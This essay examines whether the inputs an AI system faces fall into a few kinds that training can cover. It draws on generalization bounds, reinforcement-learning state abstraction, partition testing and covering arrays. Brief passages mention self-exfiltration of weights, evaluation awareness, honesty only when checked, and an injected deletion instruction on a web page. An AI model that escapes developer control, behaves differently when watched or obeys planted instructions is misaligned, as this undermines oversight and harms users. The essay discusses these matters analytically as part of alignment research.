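# Whether the situations an AI must handle reduce to a few kinds that training can cover

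## The argument from too many situations and the reply to it

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a finite set of examples and then release it into settings they cannot list in advance. How well it behaves there depends on generalization, which is how its behavior on the training examples carries over to other inputs. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because the possible inputs far outnumber any set of examples developers could collect. A common reply is that most of those inputs differ in ways that do not affect what the system should do. If two requests call for the same treatment, an example of one can stand in for the other, so training has to cover only the kinds of situation.

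### Training, fine-tuning and deployment

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, often around 100,000. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough of these steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, including text that nobody would want from an assistant.

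Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some examples pair a request with a good answer, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or another model scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer then deploys the model by opening it to users, usually with the weights held fixed. Users send prompts, and a model that works as an agent also takes in web pages, files and the output of programs it has run.

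A trained model's weights define a policy, a rule that maps each input to a response. Nobody writes this rule down, and developers can learn it only by trying inputs or studying the weights. The easiest test of generalization uses examples randomly held out from the training data. A harder test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training examples in some respect. The term means little unless that difference is specified, because a model that has seen only polite requests in English may handle rude ones but fail on requests in Swahili, or the reverse.

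### Counting the inputs

A prompt of 100 tokens is roughly 75 English words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. If a developer collects a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) tokens of text, it contains at most 10¹⁴ different stretches of 100 tokens, or one in 10⁴⁸⁶ of the possible ones.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no user will type, so the figure overstates the difficulty. But even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sensible prompts, and the same collection would hold at most one in 10¹⁶ of them. Real prompts can also run to many thousands of tokens, and each added token multiplies the total again.

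There are too many possible inputs for a developer to supply an example, or even a near-copy of one, for each. That doesn't show that a model will fail on the inputs left out. A program that adds two 20-digit numbers can receive about 10⁴⁰ different pairs, and it adds every pair correctly because a single short rule covers them all. Whether training can cover the inputs depends on how many separate things the model has to learn, which can't be determined from the number of possible inputs.

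### The reply, premise by premise

Anyone who answers the argument from too many situations by saying that the situations fall into a few kinds takes on five commitments. A useful example is a person who asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is too much.

1. Sameness. The right response depends on the kind of situation, where a kind is a set of inputs that call for the same response. A frightened parent can phrase the question in a thousand ways, and all of them call for the safe limit and the number of a poison line.
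2. Fewness. The kinds are few, or they arise from few features, a feature being any property of a situation that can bear on the right response. Here the features might include whether someone has already swallowed the pills, whether the person asking sounds desperate, and whether the question belongs to a novel in progress.
3. Uptake. A model learns the intended kinds from a manageable number of examples. It comes to respond to the despair in a message and not to the word "pills".
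4. Combination. The model handles new mixtures of familiar features. If training included despair in plain questions and fiction without despair, the model still responds properly to a despairing message in the form of a story.
5. Closure. The kinds that training omits are rare enough, or harmless enough, to accept.

With all five in place, the figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ situations is no longer alarming. Training then needs examples of every kind of situation that will occur, and a few thousand well-chosen conversations might provide them.

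### Forks with the wrong number of tines

Seth Herd argues for widening what training covers in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026). The post's main example comes from a laboratory where Herd worked, which built neural networks as models of the brain and trained one to recognize common objects. If the training pictures show forks with three tines and forks with five, a known fork seen from a new angle is an easy test, and a new fork of similar design is nearly as easy. A four-tined fork is harder because the training forks have either fewer tines or more, but never four. A fork with two or six tines is outside the range of the training examples on that feature, though it resembles them in material, shape and lighting. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unlike the training pictures in almost every way.

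Herd draws these cases as a map, with the training data as an island, the four-tined fork in a lake, the six-tined fork in a bay and the wooden one out at sea. Herd uses it to argue that the labels "in distribution" and "out of distribution" are too coarse, and that we should consider how far an input lies from the examples and in which respects. Herd estimates that most tests of AI models sit near the shore, while training a model as a chatbot and trusting the result to run the world would mean going out to sea.

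To remedy this, developers should add training examples that differ in the ways that matter, which for alignment means covering more kinds of decisions. Herd suggests conversations in which a user argues that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control to avert a disaster, or in which the model realizes that it could steer the people around it toward a world they would like better. Developers should also vary what doesn't matter, such as length, setting and incidental detail, so that the model learns to ignore it. Herd cites a 2016 project that trained a flying robot only in simulation, with widely varied wall textures, lighting and furniture, and found that it could cope with real rooms.

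A reader of the post objected that nobody knows how to map the space of possible texts in a way that identifies its relevant dimensions. Tokens have no natural order, the space has an enormous number of dimensions, and widening the training set even slightly would make its examples many orders of magnitude sparser. Herd answered that the relevant dimensions are very abstract, such as harmlessness or following instructions, and that models clearly have internal features for such things. Herd conceded that nobody knows how regular those features are. The exchange is a short version of the five-premise reply, since Herd counts features where the objector counts inputs, and the concession concerns uptake.

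A commenter in the same discussion raised a more practical difficulty, pointing out that Anthropic seemed to have tried much the same thing with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at noticing when it was being evaluated. Herd accepted this and called it bad news for alignment in general, but guessed that the examples had been too few and too alike in form. An exchange of comments is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that meets dramatic moral choices only in training could learn that the situations calling for good conduct are the ones that look like tests.

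Herd presents the proposal as only one measure among several, and found little experimental work that bears directly on alignment. Herd also suggests that developers train for "instructions from these particular people" rather than "what is good", because the first category has clearer boundaries and leaves them fewer doubtful cases to settle.

### Does the world supply the categories?

Anyone who hopes that a model will learn the intended kinds needs a reason to expect it to group situations as people do. John Wentworth proposed one in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He hypothesized that for most physical systems, a short summary of the system captures the information that matters at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

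His examples come from physics and engineering. The atoms in a gear move in countless ways, but the gear's effect on the rest of the gearbox depends on one number, its angle of rotation. When balls bounce around in a box, chaos erases all information about their starting positions, and only the energy, the number of balls and the volume remain useful for prediction. An early scientist studying a sled on a slope could have suspected that the weather, the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill affected its speed, but controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions is enough to get a consistent speed.

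If Wentworth is right, it is much easier to believe that the kinds are few and that a model will learn them, since they would exist before anyone trained a model and the model would tend to find them unprompted. But Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) gathered the claims and formally proved several theoretical results, but it also criticized the program's progress and its relevance to alignment. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not cover the right answer to a request, which is not a physical quantity like the speed of a sled. Wentworth describes the shared concepts as the things that human values are about, such as trees, cars and other people. A model could share our concepts of a person and a knife and still lack our judgment about when to give a person a knife.

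### Values without a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI alignment, has long argued that this judgment has no short description. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still leaves something out, because the owner also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description would capture all of a person's judgments, but denies that it would be short.

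The general thesis is called complexity of value. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, the thesis is that an AI's goals would need to contain a lot of information before the AI could act acceptably without further human guidance. The page contrasts this with reasoning about facts, which has a simple core, namely to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Because of that core, the abilities that evolution selected in humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes later yielded general relativity. Morality, on this view, has no such core, so an AI that does well on problems A, B and C may do badly on a very different problem D. The page gives the example of an AI trying to learn what worthwhile happiness is. The AI proposes tiny programs that receive constant reward, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a simulated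 paradise, and correcting one proposal doesn't settle the next in advance.

This directly challenges fewness, and also uptake, since labeled examples may never include the distinctions that matter. The strength of the challenge depends on what counts as "large". A description of a million bytes would be too long for any programmer to write by hand, but small compared with the billions of weights in a modern model. The abstract argument for incompressibility is that almost no string of 1,000 bytes has a much shorter description. That argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns strings picked at random, and human values are the product of evolution and culture.

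Matthew Barnett makes this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett holds that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI must learn them and that nobody can write them in by hand. GPT-4, then a leading language model, already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what a user meant. Barnett took this as evidence that one part of the problem, getting a usable statement of what people value, was easier than Yudkowsky's circle had expected. Barnett reports their reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about those values, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a similar note to the 2007 essay, saying that it is about how much must go into what an AI wants and that a superintelligence could well predict human values without sharing them.

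The reply that situations reduce to a few kinds requires a model to learn both to sort situations into those kinds and to respond correctly to each. A model might sort situations correctly when asked and still respond to them wrongly, so a good score on moral questions is evidence that it can sort them, but much weaker evidence that it will act well.

### How each premise can fail alone

None of the five premises follows from the other four, and a failure of any one can undo the reply.

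Suppose a developer sorts requests into a short list of categories that covers almost everything, and a model learns and recombines those categories perfectly. The categories can still be useless for deciding how to respond, because requests in the same category may need different responses. For example, two contracts may match on every feature used to sort them but need opposite advice because one contains an extra "not".

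Suppose a developer has a complete list of the kinds of situation an AI must handle, but the list has a billion unrelated entries. The kinds are then not few. A model could learn any one of them from a handful of examples, but nobody can pay for the several billion examples needed to cover them all.

Uptake fails when the examples fit two rules and the model learns the wrong one. Herd gives the example of a developer who rewards honest answers. The model may already distinguish being honest in general from being honest only when someone can check. If the graders could check every rewarded answer, both rules earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor the one the developer intended.

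Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and fifty can combine in about 10¹⁵. If a model learns each feature separately but goes wrong on unfamiliar combinations, the developer still has that many combinations to cover. The reply therefore has to assume that a model can handle unfamiliar combinations of features it has learned, unless the kinds of situation, combinations included, are few enough to train on one at a time.

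Closure depends on how often an omitted kind of situation occurs and how much harm a mistake does. A kind that makes up one conversation in a million appears a hundred times a day in a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes an extreme case of harm, in which a mind with nearly all of human value, but without the dislike of boredom, fills the future with one experience repeated forever. The mind can do this because it controls everything, which a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers does not. Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends on what the system has the power to do as well as on what its training left out, so a developer who gives an old model new tools can make closure false without changing the model's weights.

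## When two situations count as the same

To treat two situations as the same, we need a way of sorting situations that two people could apply and get the same result. Equivalence relations in mathematics provide one. A relation is an equivalence relation if everything is related to itself, if b is related to a whenever a is related to b, and if a is related to c whenever a is related to b and b to c. "Has the same birthday as" meets all three conditions, but "was born within a week of" fails the third. Someone born on the 1st is within a week of someone born on the 6th, who is within a week of someone born on the 11th, but the 1st and the 11th are ten days apart. An equivalence class is the set of everything related to a given thing. Each thing belongs to exactly one class, so the classes divide the whole set, as birthdays divide everyone alive into 366 groups.

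A kind of situation is the set of all situations that call for the same right response. If r(x) is the right response to input x, then x and y are of the same kind exactly when r(x) = r(y).

Many requests have more than one acceptable response, which makes r hard to define. Suppose the acceptable responses are to answer or ask a question for request A, to ask a question or decline for request B, and only to decline for request C. A and B share an acceptable response, and so do B and C, but A and C share none, so sharing an acceptable response isn't an equivalence relation. If r(x) is the whole set of acceptable responses to x, then having the same r(x) is an equivalence relation, and A, B and C are three different kinds.

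The number of kinds also depends on how finely we describe responses. A program that adds two 20-digit numbers has more than 10²⁰ different correct outputs. It faces that many kinds of situation if the response is the number it prints, but only one if the response is "add them". *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Xin Li, 2026), a mathematical treatment of what a learner can merge and forget, defines two histories as equivalent only relative to a declared family of response functions, so a different family can give different classes. Anyone who claims that situations fall into a few kinds must say what counts as one response. If the only responses are "comply" and "refuse", there are two kinds, but they don't distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

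### Similar in some respect

Similarity alone can't define kinds of situations, though people often use it to judge whether two situations are the same kind, because small differences add up. A question about a safe dose of a painkiller hardly changes if the dose goes up by one milligram, but enough such increases lead to a fatal dose. Somebody has to choose a boundary, and it will put two nearly identical questions in different classes.

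Calling two things similar also tells us almost nothing unless we say how they are alike, because any two things are alike in some respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Comparing degrees of similarity requires choosing which properties matter and how much weight to give each, and both choices depend on context. A translator might sort a hundred messages by language, a billing clerk by length and a poison specialist by danger, and each would be right for their purpose.

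The most obvious ways to compare two inputs to an AI system are by wording, topic and consequences, meaning what would happen if the system did as the input asks. None of these reliably shows whether the two inputs call for the same response. Each row of the table below compares two inputs, and for any two columns, at least one row has inputs that are the same in one column and different in the other.

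| Two inputs | Wording | Topic | Consequences | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a python?" after a message about a frozen program, and after a message about a snake in the garage | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| A parent asks for a child's safe dose of a painkiller; someone asks what dose a rival would not taste in a drink | Different | Same | Different | Different |
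| An administrator tells an agent to delete the customer records; a web page that the agent is reading contains the same instruction | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| A request for a forged prescription; a request for an email that tricks bank customers out of their passwords | Different | Different | Different | Same (decline) |

The deletion example is the hardest for any method that groups texts by resemblance, because the instruction is worded identically in each case and following it would destroy the records either way. The cases differ in who gave the instruction, so the situation has to include the instruction's source as well as its text.

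Kinds are sets of inputs, though, not sets of states of the world. Two parents may type the same message about a child who has swallowed tablets, when one saw the child take two and the other saw the child take twenty. Because the system receives the same input from both, it has to respond in the same way, which is a reason to ask how many tablets the child took.

### Merging states in reinforcement learning

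Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out precisely what a learner loses by treating different situations as one. In their standard model, the Markov decision process, an agent in one of a set of states chooses an action, which brings a reward and moves the agent to a next state with some probability. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. State abstraction means treating several states as one, so that the agent has fewer to learn about.

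*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) organized the many proposed rules for merging states into one scheme of five. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarizes the results and gives two tests for each rule. The first is whether an agent that knows the merged model can use it to plan a policy that is optimal in the original. The second is whether Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, ends in an optimal policy.

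| Merge two states when they agree on | Planning stays optimal | Q-learning stays optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of every action and its chances of leading to each merged group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, given optimal behavior afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may not settle unless the agent's behavior stays fixed while it learns |
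| The best action alone | Not always | Not always |

Merging situations whenever they share a best action is the rule that matches "same right response", and it is the only one of the five rules that can fail both tests.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small example of how merging situations that share a best action can fail. Their four-state problem is like a choice of two doors followed by a choice of two buttons. The left door gives no reward and leads to a room where either button gives 3. The right door gives 1 and leads to a room where the dashed button gives 1 and the solid button gives nothing. The left door is better, with a total of 3 against 2. The dashed button is a best choice in both rooms, so the rule allows a learner to merge them. Once they are merged, both doors seem to lead to the same place, and the right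 door gives 1 more. The learner therefore picks the right door and ends up with 2.

The merged rooms were enough to represent the best policy but not to learn it by trial and error. Jong and Stone credit this distinction to earlier work by Andrew McCallum. It matters for AI agents because this report defines a kind only by what the system should do now. Suppose an agent should stop and ask its user for permission in two situations, one in which the files are backed up and one in which they aren't. Under that definition, the two situations are the same kind. But an agent that learns from the eventual outcome needs to tell them apart to learn that backing up the files first was better.

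The harm from merging situations that share a best action depends on the form of training. Merging does no harm when each example shows the right action directly, as in fine-tuning on good answers, because the learner doesn't have to work out the value of an earlier step from what came later. It also does no harm when a question gets only a single reply. It causes problems when the learner has only a reward that arrives several steps later.

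Jong and Stone also propose a remedy, in which the agent uses the merged states only inside a temporary routine that it can choose like any other action. Where merging leads to bad moves, the agent learns in the ordinary way not to run the routine. Their test problem is a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best move until the passenger is aboard. A feature that matters in one part of a problem can thus be safe to ignore in another.

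All five rules require exact agreement, which almost never occurs in rich environments. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) addresses this difficulty by showing that when an agent merges nearly identical states, the loss of reward is bounded. Sorting conversations into kinds also requires approximate matching, since no two conversations agree exactly on everything that follows from them.

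### Partitioning inputs to test a program

Software testers faced the problem of too many inputs decades before anyone trained a chatbot. They usually use equivalence partitioning, dividing a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and testing one or a few from each. In a textbook exercise, a program takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and prints whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. There are endless triples but only a few outputs, so a handful of tests seems enough.

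One test per class would be enough if every class were homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on every input in it or fails on every input in it. In the triangle exercise, the specification puts all equilateral triples in one class, but a faulty program might get most of them right and call a few isosceles. A single equilateral test would then probably pass and miss the fault. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared testing by class with picking inputs at random from the whole domain. According to Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, a review of the debate, Weyuker and Jeng considered it extremely unusual for every class to be homogeneous.

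If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the tester instead divides the inputs into classes and runs nᵢ random tests in class i, which has failure rate θᵢ, the probability is 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Whether this improves on random testing depends on whether the classes concentrate the failures.

If a program fails on 10 of its 1,000 possible inputs, two random tests find a failure about 2% of the time. A tester who puts those 10 inputs in one class and the other 990 in another, then tests each class once, is certain to find a failure. With 100 tests, random testing finds a failure 63% of the time. A tester who makes 99 classes of one harmless input each and a last class of the remaining 901, then tests each class once, finds a failure only about 1% of the time, despite covering every class.

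Weyuker and Jeng proved that if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The two methods are equally likely to find one if the failures are spread evenly over the classes. Chen and colleagues report a later generalization to classes of any size. Testing each class in proportion to its size never does worse than random testing, and no other way of allocating tests guarantees this for every program.

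The gain over random testing can be small. On published programs with planted errors, a variant of proportional testing improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, with gains ranging from statistically insignificant to 27%. Simulations by Duran and Ntafos in 1984 had surprised the field by finding partition and random testing almost equal. However, Gutjahr (1999) showed that treating failure rates as known in advance, as Weyuker and Jeng's analysis did, systematically favors random testing, and that partition testing looks better when the rates are uncertain.

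Running a few tests in each category does not show that an AI model is safe across those categories. A category such as "medical questions" can hold millions of different inputs, and giving it the same ten tests as a narrow category repeats the mistake of the tester with 99 tiny classes. Hamlet and Taylor were otherwise skeptical of partitions, but they thought partitions were the only way to look for failures so rare and so serious that users would find them too late. A random sample of a service's traffic may contain none of the inputs that lead to a disaster, so testers have to construct that class deliberately.

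### A guarantee for K cells

Testers use classes of inputs to find faults in a finished program. Such classes can also be used to prove a limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. Xu and Mannor (2010) proved such a limit in *Robustness and Generalization* under the following conditions.

A developer has n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the model will meet later. The loss measures how bad the model's response to an input is, from 0 up to a maximum of M. Before seeing the data, the developer cuts the set of all possible examples into K cells. After training, whenever a training example and any other possible example lie in the same cell, the model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the average loss on the training examples and the expected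 loss on new ones is at most

ε + M·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof separates two ways in which performance on the training examples can differ from performance on new inputs. Within a cell, performance on a new input may be worse than on the training examples there, but by at most ε. Across cells, the sample may hold too many examples from some cells and too few from others. A standard inequality for random counts limits the total of these discrepancies to the square root above, and each unit of discrepancy adds at most M to the difference in performance.

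Let M = 1, so the average loss can be read as an error rate, and let δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000. With K = 100 cells, the numerator is 138.6 + 6.0 = 144.6, and the second term is √(144.6 / 100,000), or about 0.038. With 10,000 cells, the second term is about 0.37, and reducing it to 0.038 would take about 9.6 million examples. With more than about 72,000 cells, 100,000 examples give a second term above 1, which makes the guarantee trivial because an error rate can't exceed 1.

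Using very few cells makes ε large. If one cell holds every input, the second term almost vanishes, but ε has to cover the difference between the model's best and worst responses. Narrow cells make ε small, because everything in a cell is nearly alike, but they leave too few examples in each.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one continuous feature decides the response, and that cutting its range into K slices leaves a variation of 10/K within each slice. With n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.14 for 100 slices, 0.10 for 300 and 0.37 for 10,000, so about 300 slices is best. If a second feature mattered as much, 300 slices of each would make 90,000 cells, too many for the bound to guarantee anything. Xu and Mannor show that the developer may use whichever K gives the lowest bound when the variation does not depend on the particular sample.

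The result supports the idea that covering kinds can replace covering inputs, since it doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. But it supports less than the five premises require. The quantity ε describes the trained model's behavior, so two inputs may call for the same response and still get very different ones from the model. Whether they do depends on uptake, which the definition of a kind can't settle. The guarantee also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and it applies only to average error. A cell that holds one input in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the expected error when M = 1, even if the model fails on every input in the cell and someone dies as a result.

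Actual gaps may be much smaller than this upper bound. Later researchers have tightened the second term. According to *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), the main improvement of this kind did not change the role of ε, so it is no less of a problem when the model treats members of the same cell differently.

### Two responses and the border between them

The boundary between requests an assistant should comply with and requests it should refuse can be very complicated, so having only two possible responses does not mean there are only a few kinds of situation. Suppose a man asks for help moving money out of his mother's bank account. The assistant should not help without knowing more. If he adds that she has given him power of attorney, it should help. If he then mentions that she withdrew it last month, it should not. If he then explains that a court restored it yesterday,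 it should help after all.

In Xu and Mannor's first example, a classifier gives every input one of two labels, and no training example lies closer than a distance γ to the boundary between them. To get ε = 0, they cut the input space into regions no more than γ across, then double the number of regions to allow for the two labels. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.1, K is 20 with one feature. With ten features, a comparison of volumes shows that K must be more than 8 trillion, although there are still only two labels.

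This shows that having few classes doesn't guarantee that a few examples are enough. It doesn't show that the boundary in any real task is complicated, and K is only what this method of proof needs, so a learner may need much less. For example, if a flat boundary separates two classes in ten dimensions, a learner that looks for flat boundaries can find it from a modest number of examples. At the other extreme, if a coin toss decides the right response to each of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, there are still two classes, but the resulting table of 131,072 bytes almost certainly has no much shorter description.

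Where a task falls between these extremes depends partly on the features used to describe it. The boundary between the two responses is complicated if it is described by the wording of the man's messages, but simple if it is described by whether he has authority over the account today. A model that has learned to track authority needs few examples here, while one that has learned only to react to phrases such as "power of attorney" needs a great many. So anyone who argues that situations reduce to a few kinds has to claim that a short list of features makes the boundary simple. That claim is much stronger than the claim that there are two responses, and it can fail if features interact or if a word like "authority" leaves some cases unsettled.

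### Knowing the kinds before learning them

Defining kinds by the right response is somewhat circular. To sort inputs into kinds, a developer would need to know the right response to each input, and would then not need to train a model to find it.

Hamlet and Taylor found the same circularity in software testing and stated it as a theorem. Suppose a tester groups a program's inputs by the output the program gives, groups them again by the output the specification requires, and takes every overlap between the two groupings. If one test from each overlap passes, the program is correct, because any input from an overlap where the two outputs differ would fail. But to list the overlaps, the tester must already know whether any input gets the wrong output, which is the same as knowing whether the program is correct. They called this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing."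 They compared a tester who draws up a partition after learning of the fault to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows that examples alone don't break the circle. He defined "grue" to cover things that people examine before some future date and find green, and all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald not examined before that date is grue only if it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from cases requires distinguishing predicates that we can extend to new cases from those we can't. Uptake can fail for the same reason when the labeled conversations fit more than one rule.

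But this circularity is less of a problem for training than for testing. A developer can use the kinds without listing them, as long as people can recognize the right response to a case when they see it, which is far easier than describing every case in advance. A nurse who could never write out every kind of question about painkillers can still label a thousand such questions. Whether the model then labels new questions as the nurse would is an empirical question.

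Learners can also acquire the classes in one setting and use them in another. Jong and Stone's method examines policies that an agent has learned in one problem, finds the features that made no difference to the best action, and lets the agent ignore them in related problems. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm solves a sample of problems and, for a new problem, keeps every feature that mattered in at least one of them. This answers the charge of circularity, since the classes come from problems already solved. But Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that if the sample is small, or the new problem is of a rare type, the features the algorithm keeps may not be enough to find the best policy.

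Xin Li makes the related, more general point that putting an unseen case in a cell with familiar ones does not by itself show that they behave alike. In one of Li's examples, two situations have the same outcome if the agent waits and different outcomes if it acts. An agent that has only ever waited has no grounds for treating them as the same, however many times it has seen both. Similarly, two requests may look equivalent in every conversation a developer has collected but turn out to differ once the model has tools to act on them.

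## How many features matter, and how many must be taken together

The claim that situations fall into a few kinds can mean that there are few categories of response, that few features bear on the response, or that people need to consider only a few features at once. Any one of these can be true without the others. A parole board has only two responses, to grant or refuse release, but it may weigh three hundred facts about a prisoner. If each fact only raises or lowers a score, the board needs three hundred weights, and it can judge a prisoner with an unfamiliar mixture of facts by adding up the weights. But if every fact can change the significance of every other, ten yes-or-no facts may require 1,024 separate judgments, one for each combination.

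### Safe alone, dangerous together

Nitroglycerin relieves chest pain, and sildenafil, sold as Viagra, treats impotence. Each is safe for most people who take it as prescribed, but together they can lower blood pressure enough to kill. A chatbot that has learned only whether each drug is safe on its own will give a dangerous answer to a man who asks about taking both.

This is an interaction, because the effect of one feature (taking sildenafil) on the right response depends on another (taking nitroglycerin). The order of an interaction is the number of features that must occur together to produce it. A drug that is dangerous for everyone involves one feature, while the danger of taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin involves two. If a pair of drugs were dangerous only for people with kidney disease, the order would be three.

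Some apparent interactions disappear when a model tracks the right quantity, just as tracking authority simplified the case of the mother's bank account. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a person who takes a safe dose of painkillers and a safe dose of a cold remedy can exceed the daily limit. The amounts of paracetamol add, so a model that tracks the total doesn't need to learn which pairs of these products are dangerous. Nitroglycerin and sildenafil are dangerous together but share no ingredient, although a model that knows how each acts on blood vessels could still predict the danger.

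### Eight tests for twenty features

Software testers who expect faults to come from small combinations of conditions use combinatorial interaction testing. They pick a number t and choose a set of tests, called a covering array, so that for any t features, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover every pair of values for any two switches: all off, and the three settings with exactly two switches on.

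Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations but form only 190 pairs. Each pair can take four values, which makes 760 cases to cover. Each test covers 190 of these, one for each pair. Four tests would be enough if they never covered the same case twice, but some overlap is unavoidable, and the smallest number that works is eight.

The number comes from a formula that, as *Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) notes, Kleitman and Spencer proved and Katona proved independently. With N tests, the largest number of yes-or-no features whose pairs a tester can cover is

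k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Seven tests handle C(6, 4) = 15 features, which is too few. Eight tests handle C(7, 4) = 35.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to build the eight tests. Every feature is "no" in the first test and "yes" in exactly four of the other seven, and no two features have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so twenty features can each have their own set. Any two features then take all four combinations of values. Both are "no" in the first test. Each is "yes" in some test where the other is "no", because their sets are different but the same size. Both are "yes" in at least one test, because two sets of four with no test in common would need eight tests and only seven are available. Proving that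 seven tests can't handle more than 15 features is harder and uses a theorem by Erdős, Ko and Rado about overlapping sets.

Covering every combination of more features at a time takes more tests. Lawrence and colleagues list the smallest possible number of tests for 12 yes-or-no features, which have 4,096 combinations in all. Where the exact number is unknown, the table gives the known range.

| Order covered | Tests needed for 12 features |
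|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 to 64 |
| 6 | 96 to 128 |

For yes-or-no features, each step up in order roughly doubles the number of tests, but adding features increases it very little. By the same formula, 18 tests cover every pair among 24,310 features. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which 33 tests cover every triple of 34 yes-or-no features, which have about 17 billion possible combinations. The number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of features, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the order. A long list of features is therefore manageable if the order is low. Features with many values require far more tests. For 20 features with ten values each, covering every group of four may take 20,000 tests.

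These figures apply to testing. A short list of tests that covers every pair of features is no evidence that a short list of examples would teach a learner to handle every pair. A tester who sees a wrong answer has found a fault, even without knowing which pair caused it, but a learner has to work out what each feature and pair contributes. Suppose the right response depends on a score with a starting value, a contribution from each of 20 features and a correction for each pair. The learner has to work out 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 numbers, and eight examples aren't enough for that. If the score has corrections for every group of up to six features, there are 60,460 numbers. A learner needs far fewer examples if most of the corrections are zero, or if pretraining has already taught it most of them.

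### How many conditions trigger a software fault

Testing every combination of up to a given number of conditions is enough only if no failure needs more conditions than that. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was developing to collect and store scientific data. They recorded how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

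They compared the results with earlier studies. One covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Another, *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002), classified 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added data on network security software. The table shows the percentage of each system's failures that took no more than the given number of conditions to trigger.

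| Conditions, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

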